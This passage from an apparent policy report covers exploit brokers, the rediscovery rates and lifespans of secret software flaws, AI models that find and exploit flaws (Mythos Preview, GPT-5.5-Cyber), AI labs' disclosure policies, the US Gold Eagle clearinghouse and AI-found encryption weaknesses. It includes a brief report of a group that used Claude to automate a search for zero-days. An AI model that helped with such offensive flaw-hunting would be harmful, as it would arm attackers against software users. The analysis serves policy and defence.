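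On the day of the sentence, the US government imposed sanctions on Sergey Zelenyuk and his company Matrix, which trades as Operation Zero. The Treasury Department said in *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* that the company had acquired the eight stolen tools and sold them to at least one unauthorised user, which it did not name. A US prosecutor alleged in the plea announcement that foreign hackers had "likely" used the exploits against many victims, but did not cite a traced attack.

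### Where American tools have turned up

An iPhone toolkit called Coruna may have come from the same company. Google described it in March 2026 as a set of 23 exploits for iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023. *Google's Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (Daring Fireball, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Google treats the toolkit as an example of how advanced hacking tools spread. A government customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor used it first, against a few chosen targets. Russian government spies then used it against some Ukrainians, and later Chinese criminals used it on a large scale to steal money and cryptocurrency.

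Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant developed at least part of Coruna (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, 2026). A specialist told Wired he also thought the code was very likely American. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that this was the first case his team had seen of US government tools reaching both adversaries and criminals. The EternalBlue leak of 2017 was an earlier case.

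Nobody has established how the Coruna toolkit leaked, according to Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch*, a blog post on the TechCrunch report. The dates allow a link to Williams, but the first government customer could also have lost the toolkit, or someone could have captured it from an attack. The criminals' campaigns show that an exploit keeps some resale value long after the phone's maker has released safer software, because many people do not update their phones.

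The Williams case shows the limits of controlling exploits by contract. Trenchant had agreed to exclusivity with its customers, but one of its managers violated the agreement for about three years without their knowledge. His criminal punishment could not retrieve the exploits. The surest remedy was to tell the makers of the affected products so they could patch the flaws, but the patches would also have made the exploits useless to the United States. Neither of the Justice Department's announcements mentions whether anyone warned the makers.

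Sellers also have to guard against theft by outsiders. North Korean hackers have targeted vulnerability researchers since 2022 to steal their exploits, according to DeSombre Bernsen. Researchers told her that foreign intelligence officers approach them at conferences, pretending to work for a Five Eyes government.

### Attempts at control

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put COSEINC, an exploit firm in Singapore, on its Entity List alongside companies connected with Pegasus. The list restricts American exports to the foreign companies on it. DeSombre Bernsen thinks COSEINC had probably been selling exploits to the Chinese government. Its founder, Thomas Lim, had said in 2014 that he would have no problem doing so. She also cites a report in Intelligence Online that the firm kept working for a Chinese company after the listing.

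A listing puts more pressure on a company that depends on Western business. The Commerce Department removed Sandvine, which makes equipment for monitoring internet traffic, from the list in October 2024 after the company adopted human rights reforms. Most Chinese hacking contractors lack this incentive to reform. American indictments name people who were unlikely to travel to a country that would extradite them, and sanctions target firms with few Western customers. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that Chinese intelligence managers face few consequences when investigators identify their operations.

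Operation Zero may be equally hard to hurt, since it openly advertises the Russian government as a customer. The US sanctions against it were the first under a US law on trade secret theft, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026). They may do more to deter Western researchers from selling to the company than to stop Russian agencies from buying from it.

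The United States has also restricted its own purchases. A 2023 executive order bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the US government or a significant risk of improper use by foreign governments. The order covers complete spyware systems but not individual exploits. American interest in the industry evidently continued, since an American investment firm bought the Israeli spyware maker Paragon in 2024.

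Technology companies have sued spyware vendors. WhatsApp sued NSO Group in 2019 for using WhatsApp to deliver its Pegasus spyware, and won under the main US anti-hacking law, even though NSO was probably acting for a government customer. The ruling also worries the US government's suppliers. The law's exemption for national security work would probably protect them, but no court has tested it.

These measures have not visibly shrunk the trade. Charrier and colleagues found that the spyware company Intellexa had adapted its operations by late 2025 and was still supplying high-paying customers. The vendors' share of attributed zero-days passed that of state groups about four years after the 2021 listings. The trade might have grown faster without the restrictions, but there is no comparison to test this.

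The broadest international effort is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024. Its April 2025 code of practice for governments is "voluntary and non-binding" (Pall Mall Process, 2025). Twenty-one governments supported the code at its launch (French Foreign Ministry, *Communiqué conjoint de la France et du Royaume-Uni*, 2025), and 27 had signed by July 2026. If British intelligence is right that about 100 countries have bought these tools, more than 70 of the buyers have not signed. China had not engaged with the process by mid-2025.

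The governments most in need of restraint have little reason to join the Pall Mall Process, an international effort to curb the abuse of commercial spyware. At least 19 of the 48 governments that Freedom House has identified as persecuting critics abroad use such spyware, according to its *How Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse*. Most countries known or believed to use commercial hacking tools have limited oversight of those tools, according to Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall*.

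The process has also had trouble reaching the sellers. The Record reported from the Paris conference where governments agreed on the code that the companies taking part, such as Thales and NCC Group, do not sell the kind of spyware that prompted the process. Conference participants told the publication that they saw no agreement on how the code would change what companies do. Britain and France have since begun a private consultation on good practice for the industry, according to the UK government.

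## How long does a secret flaw last now that AI finds flaws too?

A government that keeps a flaw secret is counting on nobody else finding and reporting it for some time. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often others find the same flaws. One found that outsiders publish about 6 percent of a stock of secret flaws in a typical year, and the other that about 13 percent of serious flaws are found by more than one party. AI tools have since made searching much cheaper. They have probably reduced how long flaws stay secret in the software that defenders check most closely, but nobody has measured by how much, and software makers seem to be repairing flaws far more slowly than AI tools find them.

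### The two studies

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon, examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and the flaws behind them. They came from a private research group, which Ablon calls BUSBY and treats as a stand-in for a government's hackers. Her team checked which flaws had since become public. Many were still secret when the study ended, so the team used survival analysis, which medical researchers also use when some patients outlive a trial. The flaws stayed secret for an estimated 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

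The team also calculated that outsiders found and published 0.87 percent of BUSBY's secret flaws in a given 90-day period, 5.7 percent in a given year and 40 percent over the whole fourteen years. Ablon found no trait, such as the type of flaw, that reliably predicted a long or short life, probably because the sample was too small.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two independent parties reported the same flaw to a product's maker. They looked at 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and the encryption software OpenSSL, which contained Heartbleed. Of these, 340 (12.7 percent) had a second finder. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android.

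A higher figure of 15 to 20 percent still circulates. It comes from the first version of the Harvard study, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported in 2017. Herr and colleagues revised the figure that October, after discovering that some of Chrome's apparent duplicates were repeat reports from the same person or from Google's own automated testing system. They also dropped their July claim that others rediscovering secret American flaws might explain up to a third of the zero-days detected each year. Outsiders know too little about what the government holds to support that claim.

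### Why the rates differ

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. Herr and colleagues used products whose code anyone can read and which many researchers search for cash rewards. BUSBY picked flaws that were worth exploiting, and 123 of its 207 were in products whose makers keep the code private, so fewer people could have found them. Severity also seems to matter among the easier targets. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 percent of its most serious flaws had a second finder, compared with 28.1 percent in the next grade down.

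Each method also misses some discoveries. Herr and colleagues could count a second finder only if the second report came before the patch, because nobody has much reason to report a flaw that is already fixed. For free software, the patch can come as soon as a week after the first report. OpenSSL's records credit one finder for Heartbleed, although two groups found it within days of each other. The true rediscovery rate for these products is therefore probably higher than 12.7 percent.

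Ablon's method misses any flaw that another government found and kept to itself, because she could count only flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of secrecy worry most about those flaws. Neither study can estimate how many flaws the American and Chinese stocks have in common, which is what an equities board would most like to know. The Shadow Brokers leak offers a hint, since someone else had already found one of five serious flaws in the leaked NSA tools. Herr and colleagues warn against reading much into that, because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the five represent.

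The results are closer than the headline rates are. If flaws become public at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years means losing about 13.5 percent of them each year, close to the 12.7 percent that Herr and colleagues found. Ablon's 5.7 percent is the median yearly rate, so it doesn't reflect how bad the worst years were. BUSBY may have lost few flaws in most years but many in a handful of others.

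The difference matters over several years. If the yearly chance that someone else finds a flaw is *r*, the chance that someone has found it after *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. After five years, Ablon's 5.7 percent gives 1 − 0.943^5, or about 25 percent. The revised Harvard rate gives 49 percent, and the 15 percent from its first version gives 56 percent. Ablon's average life of 6.9 years gives 52 percent. For a flaw kept for five years, as the NSA reportedly kept the one behind EternalBlue, 50 percent is a better guess than 25 percent.

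The formula assumes that the risk stays the same every year, which is only roughly true. BUSBY lost a quarter of its flaws in the first year and a half, which would have taken two years at a steady rate. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of second reports arrived within a month of the first. A flaw that survives its early months may be at somewhat lower risk than a new one.

### How many flaws a state can hold

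Average life also determines how large a stock of flaws a state can maintain. A stable stock loses as many flaws each year as it gains, so its size is the number gained each year multiplied by their average life in years. Ten new flaws a year support a stock of 69 if flaws last 6.9 years on average, and a stock of ten if they last one year.

A lifespan of one year may be more accurate for some products. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average shelf life he had seen was about a year, with a range of one month to three years. Sellers have some interest in customers expecting to need replacements, but a later RAND study also found short lives. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, estimated how long 233 flaws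 had been usable, using data up to August 2022. The last column below shows the stock calculation using the study's averages.

| Product type | Average usable life | Stock from ten new flaws a year |
|---|---|---|
| Business network equipment and email servers | 1,115 days | 31 |
| Home routers and connected devices | 1,078 days | 30 |
| Firewalls and other security products | 516 days | 14 |
| Desktop operating systems | 165 days | 5 |
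| Phones | 132 days | 4 |
| Desktop software, including browsers | 126 days | 3 |

The averages are rough. The first three rows are based on ten, eight and nine flaws. Tierney and colleagues rarely knew when a flaw had entered a product, so they counted from the last major release before its discovery, which understates the age of flaws that were already there before that release. They also included only flaws that somebody had found and the maker had patched, so the longest-lived secrets are missing. But the ranking makes sense, because phone makers in their data issued minor updates about every 20 days on average, and makers of industrial control systems about every 178 days.

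Flaws that don't last long are expensive for the holder. Using illustrative prices, Tierney and colleagues simulated a programme that had to keep at least five tools working for five years, and put the cost at between $125 million and $375 million. DeSombre Bernsen estimates that an exploit can take six to eighteen months to develop, and some flaws would become unusable in that time. If flaws last a year on average and disappear at a steady rate, about 63 percent would be lost during a twelve-month project, compared with 13 percent if they last 6.9 years. BUSBY's staff finished more than 70 percent of their exploits within a month, but much of that work dates from before makers hardened their products.

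Suppose China's reporting rule gave the state 1,000 reports of unpatched flaws a year, and software makers fixed each one in the nine days that Mandiant once measured. The state would have about 25 usable flaws on any given day, and barely a week to write an exploit for each. Its hackers would gain a lot from a tool that wrote exploits in hours.

### What Mythos changed

On 7 April 2026 the frontier lab Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and wrote exploits for them without human direction. Anthropic did not release it to the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give a few major technology companies access, so that they could look for flaws before attackers had similar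 tools.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found the largest improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. In November 2025 the institute estimated that such abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

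In June, the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It judged the gain in writing exploits to be real and large, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but found the gain in finding flaws unclear. Glasswing produced a surge of reports, but Anthropic had put more than $100 million into the effort, and nobody knows how many of the same flaws an older model would have found with that budget.

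A state that holds secret flaws can use AI to turn more of them into working tools before they become useless. It may also need fewer secret flaws, because AI makes known flaws quicker to use. Healey cites a test in which Mythos Preview produced eight different exploits from already public flaws in a few hours, for well under $20,000. Mature cyber commands still rely mainly on known exploits, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*.

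As tools for finding flaws improve, a flaw becomes harder to keep secret. Herr and colleagues noted that people who use the same search tool tend to find the same flaws, so a widely available tool makes rediscovery more likely. A routine scan by a product's maker may now find a flaw that a government researcher found in 2020 after months of reading code.

Anthropic could not keep this ability to itself for long. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that by May, outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at both tasks, although early users found that skilled people still had to direct the models and check their results. Rob Joyce, who led the 2017 revision of the American equities process, expected adversaries to have similar tools within six to eighteen months (*Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*,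 2026). The six-month mark passed in October. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries to mean that the ability cannot be confined to well-meaning users.

### Have attackers sped up?

If AI were helping attackers a great deal, we would expect them to exploit new flaws sooner. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, reports in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The change looks smaller in VulnCheck's underlying counts.

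| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 days to a year after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 36.2% | 29.9% |

The share of these flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication barely changed, from 38 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in the first half of 2026. The median fell because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old. The share used on or before the day of publication, which includes the zero-days, went down. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that this share was 23.6 percent in 2024, so 2025 may simply have been a high year.

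The share in the first month after publication did rise, from 9 to 15 percent. This would be expected if attackers had become faster at turning published flaws into exploits but no better at finding unknown ones, and it fits Epoch AI's verdict. But the evidence is thin, partly because the data end in June, when few outsiders had used the strongest models. A third of the flaws were in software for running websites, much of it WordPress add-ons, and these are weak evidence about espionage. Like Google's counts, the figures also leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

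Healey writes that the gap between disclosure and the first confirmed attack has shrunk from ten months to three hours in five years. VulnCheck's median is 80 days, so the two figures must measure different things. An average that counted attacks before publication as negative days would be much lower, which may explain part of the difference. For a typical exploited flaw, VulnCheck's figure is the safer guide because its counts can be checked.

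VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI tools. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same as the 1.4 percent for all flaws. AI-found flaws therefore don't seem unusually dangerous once public. The comparison leaves out flaws that attackers have found with AI and kept secret, since those have no public entry.

### More reports than repairs

The number of published flaws grew by 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while attackers' use of flaws grew by 10 percent. VulnCheck's ratio of flaws that attackers start using in a period to flaws published in that period fell from 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Attackers may still catch up, because they often begin using a flaw months or years after its publication.

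Repairs seem to be falling behind. In May Anthropic said that its models had made 23,019 findings, and published a ledger of 1,611 entries. By the time of VulnCheck's review, Anthropic had added nothing to the ledger. VulnCheck could match only 126 of the findings to published flaws, one of which attackers had used. More than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy. Makers usually publish a flaw once they have a fix, so the 126 matches, about 0.5 percent of the findings, suggest that makers had repaired few of them. VulnCheck sells flaw data and is openly sceptical of Anthropic's claims, and its analyst may have missed some matches because he collected the data himself. Some findings may also be harmless, and a maintainer has to work that out before writing a fix.

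Repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it because engineers must write the patch, test that it breaks nothing else and persuade owners to install it. Healey puts the average time that organisations take to patch at 243 days. A state can use a secret flaw until the target installs the fix, so the flaw may stay useful to it long after others have found it. In the meantime the flaw is more dangerous to everyone else, since more people know about it. A frontier lab that installs patches within days would be much better protected than the average owner, but only against flaws that the software's makers have already fixed.

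### Will the supply run out?

Researchers were debating a version of this question in 2005, when Eric Rescorla argued that finding and patching flaws did little lasting good. Andy Ozment replied with Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited more than one finder for just under 8 percent of flaws. The dispute depended on how many flaws a program contains. If there are so many that two searchers rarely find the same one, fixing any particular flaw takes little away from an attacker, but if there are few, each fix takes away more. Ablon likewise wrote that long lives and low rediscovery rates may mean that programs contain many flaws.

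Researchers can use rediscovery to estimate how many flaws a program has, much as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging a catch, releasing it and counting the tagged fish in the next catch. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws and 80 are the same, the program probably has about 125. If only ten are the same, it probably has about 1,000. Searches with similar AI models are not independent because they will tend to miss the same flaws, so the method would underestimate the total.

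One forecast is that defenders will find and fix most of the flaws. According to Healey, Joyce compares the coming years to a cleansing forest fire of old software. Healey thinks a healthier ecosystem could follow, but only after "years of hell". In software that defenders had thoroughly searched, a state would find fewer flaws and keep each for less time. A state that found ten flaws a year and kept each for an average of 6.9 years would have a stock of 69. If it found two a year and kept each for an average of one year, it would have two. The remaining flaws would be very valuable, and the state would save them for its most important targets or go back to using stolen passwords and recruited insiders.

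The other forecast is that each new model will find flaws that the last one missed. Past searches give this some support. About a dozen years ago, an automated system called Mayhem found nearly 14,000 distinct flaws in a version of Linux, 250 of them new, yet Mythos Preview later found decades-old flaws in the Linux kernel. Developers also add new flaws whenever they change their code. On this forecast, flaws would not stay secret for long, but a state with a strong model could replace them as quickly as it lost them. A state that found 100 new flaws a year, each lasting a year, could keep a stock of 100, more than the 69 in the earlier example. How long a flaw lasted would depend mostly on how soon defenders had a model as good as the one that found it.

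A fair test would be to run each new model over code that an earlier one has already searched and count the flaws it finds. The jump in published flaws in early 2026 doesn't settle the question, because many of them probably come from code that nobody had searched this way before. The second forecast looks more likely for the next year or two, if only because thousands of flaws that AI tools have already found are probably still unfixed.

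Neither forecast covers everything that runs on a network. Joyce says Glasswing will harden a handful of platforms and leave out industrial controllers, old business applications and devices that will never get another update. Healey adds home routers and hospital equipment. In Tierney and colleagues' data, flaws in network equipment already lasted longest, and Chinese state groups already favour devices at the edge of a network. Some AI software is exposed too. Of the 495 flaws that attackers first used in early 2026, 28 were in products for building or running AI systems. In one such product, VulnCheck saw intruders collect login credentials, probably including some for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. A state that wants long-lasting flaws will probably look in places like these, where defenders have not yet used their best models.

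## Who controls the flaws that AI companies find?

AI companies decide what happens to most of the flaws their models find. The European Act requires makers to report flaws only in their own products, and China's regulations, read literally, do the same. In the United States, reporting to Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse, is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a policy of privately telling a product's maker about flaws, and both policies allow exceptions. In December 2026 the two companies disclosed that they had found weaknesses in encryption now in use. After consulting the US government, they kept the details secret.

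### How much one company holds

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). It gave these figures for the year to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
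| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers, the people who look after open-source software, had patched about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported, leaving nearly 4,500 without a known fix. Some of the reports were only days old, so the patched share should rise.

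Up to 4,100 more had passed the outside review, but Anthropic had not reported them. Some will be duplicates or bugs that no maintainer would fix, though Anthropic acknowledges that it has confirmed many real flaws faster than it can report them. About 28,000 other candidates had not been reviewed or reported to maintainers. The reviewers found 94 percent of their sample to be real, but Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings, so the rate for the rest could differ.

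The US government disclosed 39 flaws through its equities process in fiscal 2023. Anthropic reported 130 times as many in a year. The flaws the government disclosed were probably more useful to hackers on average, because an agency had usually looked for them to use in an operation. Even so, a private company now makes far more decisions about unpatched flaws than the equities board is known to make.

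### The rules the companies wrote

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company first tells the software's maker about a flaw, then publishes the details after a set time or once a patch is out. The deadline for publishing is 90 days for flaws that Anthropic reports before 1 January 2027. After that it falls to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maker who is working on a fix can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, with a possible seven more. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch is released before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it.

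The deadline for disclosing a flaw runs only from the day Anthropic reports it. The company also promises not to send a project more reports than its maintainers can handle, so a confirmed flaw can wait in Anthropic's queue with no deadline. The shorter limits will be hard to keep. If maintainers go on patching slowly, Anthropic will have to publish details of many unfixed flaws or make many exceptions, which the policy allows for any "compelling security-related reason". VulnCheck found that the company has already struggled with the 90-day limit.

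Anthropic also promises that a human researcher will generally confirm each finding before the company reports it. Yet it sent 63 percent of its reports without a check by the outside firms, partly because some maintainers asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic's own staff may have checked some of those reports.

Anthropic's public ledger lets outsiders hold the company to account later. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and check whether the two codes match. Outsiders can't use the ledger to detect a flaw that Anthropic has decided never to report, because it would not be listed.

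OpenAI keeps more discretion. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review each report, makes disclosure private by default, and sets no fixed timetable. OpenAI may publish without the software maker's consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maker is not acting on it. The policy includes no public ledger.

OpenAI may also report a flaw to CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, or to similar bodies in other countries, without the maker's consent and "in addition to, or instead of" telling the maker. This is useful when a maker has gone out of business or doesn't reply. It also means that OpenAI could lawfully tell a government about a flaw that the maker doesn't know about, the kind that hackers value most, though nothing suggests that it has. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside coordinator if a maker doesn't reply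 within 15 days, but has no rule on telling governments.

Either company's reports can also reach the Chinese state through the maker of the flawed product. A maker covered by China's 2021 regulations must pass the technical details to MIIT within two days.

### Who gets the models first

A company that controls a strong model also controls who can search for flaws with it. According to *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, while OpenAI offers its cyber models in tiers to a wider set of defenders who qualify. Ee and Kraprayoon support restricting access because it gives defenders a head start, but they think both companies lack a plan for using the time. Hospitals and water utilities often have no staff who could use such a model. Anthropic's first Glasswing group was also mostly large American firms, and restricted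 access makes it hard for outsiders to check the developer's claims about its model. Ee and Kraprayoon note that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best models by about eight months.

Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that the first partners asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so that findings could spread further. Wider sharing helps other defenders and puts more copies of the findings into circulation.

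Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who advises Anthropic, described Glasswing in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* as an early attempt by a private company to run its own equities process. The comparison fits the choices about whom to tell and when. It fits less well on the central question before the government's board, whether to use a flaw or have it fixed, because Anthropic's stated aim is to help defenders. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, added that an equities process disappoints when a government warns a vendor and the vendor is slow to act. Anthropic now has that problem with thousands of flaws at once.

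### Gold Eagle

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with the NSA and CISA among the agencies involved. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which ones need fixing first. It also helps distribute the patches.

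In mid-July the government announced Gold Eagle, a joint effort by the White House, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War to coordinate the handling of software flaws. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in flaws and that open-source groups and critical infrastructure companies, which it did not name, had helped to build it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*, said the announcement gave little detail about how the system works. Muncaster (2026), in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, reported that it is believed to rely on VINCE, a reporting system that the government already runs with Carnegie Mellon University.

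Gold Eagle cannot make a company hand over a flaw or make a software maker fix one. The order describes the collaboration as voluntary, and the government says it is using only its existing powers. Those powers let CISA issue binding directives, but only to civilian federal agencies.

The administration argues that government and industry waste effort by searching separately, and that pooling findings lets defenders fix the worst flaws before adversaries find them. Practitioners who spoke to Muncaster mostly accepted the first point but doubted that it matters much. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that security teams already had more flaws than they could fix before AI began finding more. He noted that federal agencies are missing mandatory deadlines on CISA's list of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to use. Justin Beals of Strike Graph asked who would be responsible for repairs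 once the findings were shared. Both work for firms that sell security or compliance services, but Anthropic's repair figures support them. A month later, the experts in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Neither the order nor the announcement explains how Gold Eagle will protect its collection of unpatched flaws. For early access to AI models, the order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against untrustworthy insiders, but its paragraph on the clearinghouse has no equivalent requirements.

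Both documents also leave open whether the government may use a reported flaw for hacking. The NSA is helping to set up the clearinghouse, and it is also the main American hacking agency. The equities process offers little protection because, under the 2017 charter, a flaw drops out of review once the software's maker knows about it. If a company told both the maker and Gold Eagle, the board would not review the flaw, which could stay usable for months while the maker worked on a patch. No public evidence shows that the NSA has used a Gold Eagle report this way. A written ban, like the one that critics of the European Act asked for, would barely restrict the government if it has no such plans, and would make companies more willing to take part.

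### The government's own use of the models

Under the same executive order, the NSA's director decides before AI models are released, with the help of classified tests, which ones are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to pick those partners. The order rules out a mandatory licence.

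A developer that gives early access can negotiate conditions on its use, but the order does not specify them. An agency could use the 30 days only to measure a model's abilities, or it could also run the model against software it wants to break into. The order does not forbid the second use, though the agreements might.

Public accounts mostly describe defensive uses. The Pentagon has been using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government, even as it moves away from Anthropic's products, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. But the government runs much of the same software as everyone else, so a flaw that a model finds in a government server often exists in foreign servers too. The agency can then choose whether to have the flaw patched or keep it secret.

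Buchanan expected a state with such a model to use it secretly, either to spy or to gain access to networks it might want to disrupt later. The lack of public evidence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that it isn't happening.

### China's warning, and its own rule

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in the journal of the country's internet regulator that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that put China's critical infrastructure at risk. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He also criticised American export controls and closed AI systems. He presented China as the more open alternative and did not discuss China's own hacking.

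Chen's ministry already does what he described on a smaller scale. It runs the CNNVD, the database to which 151 Chinese companies had to supply software flaws in 2023. His warning was also politically useful because it supports Beijing's case for Chinese models. But the underlying worry is reasonable, since Chinese organisations run much of the same software as American ones, and American companies have the best tools for finding its flaws for now.

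Chinese users can sometimes access those tools anyway. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to automate a search for flaws and found several zero-days in a major security product. Two of the group's members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

China's 2021 regulations do not distinguish between flaws that people find and flaws that AI finds. A product's provider must report flaws in either case, so a Chinese company that scans its own product with AI has 48 hours to tell MIIT what it learns. Students or an AI company searching other people's software have no such duty, though the limits on publishing still apply to them. The Alibaba case suggests that officials might expect a large company to report such flaws anyway. Those expectations would matter more if a Chinese company built something like Mythos, because a single scan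 could find thousands of flaws in foreign software.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption protects data with mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely slow to solve without the key. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But on the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

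Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, said the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. He referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA.

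The companies identified themselves on 5 December. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses do not affect the official American post-quantum standards. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

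Nobody has fully explained the secrecy in public, but the most likely reason is that a mathematical weakness in encryption cannot be patched. Users have to replace the affected encryption, which takes years, and spies already store intercepted messages in the hope of reading them later. Publishing a method would help those spies immediately and could not protect the messages they have already collected. The companies did publish when it was harmless. Days earlier, Anthropic had released unrelated papers on post-quantum encryption, one of which described an attack that would be hopelessly impractical to carry out, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

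The secrecy also prevents independent cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are, and owners from telling which of their systems to replace first. The NSA, which advised on the disclosure, also breaks foreign encryption, so it may be able to use the findings against others until they switch to other encryption. But it has publicly called for everyone to move faster, which would shorten that advantage and suggests that it is not simply keeping the weaknesses for its own use.

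The responses of those who know the details give a rough idea of the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and will move critical systems sooner. An order from June requires US agencies to finish moving their most important systems by 2030, except for digital signatures, which have until 2031. Britain has kept its 2030 target. The companies closest to the discovery have chosen a date about three years earlier than the official ones, though part of the gap is practical, because a technology company can change its systems faster than a government can.

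It is uncertain how long the secret will last. Two companies independently found weaknesses of this kind within a few months, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. They note in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing research. A third developer with a comparable model could find the weaknesses without stealing anything, and a hostile government that found them would have no reason to announce it.

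### A second reason to break into a lab

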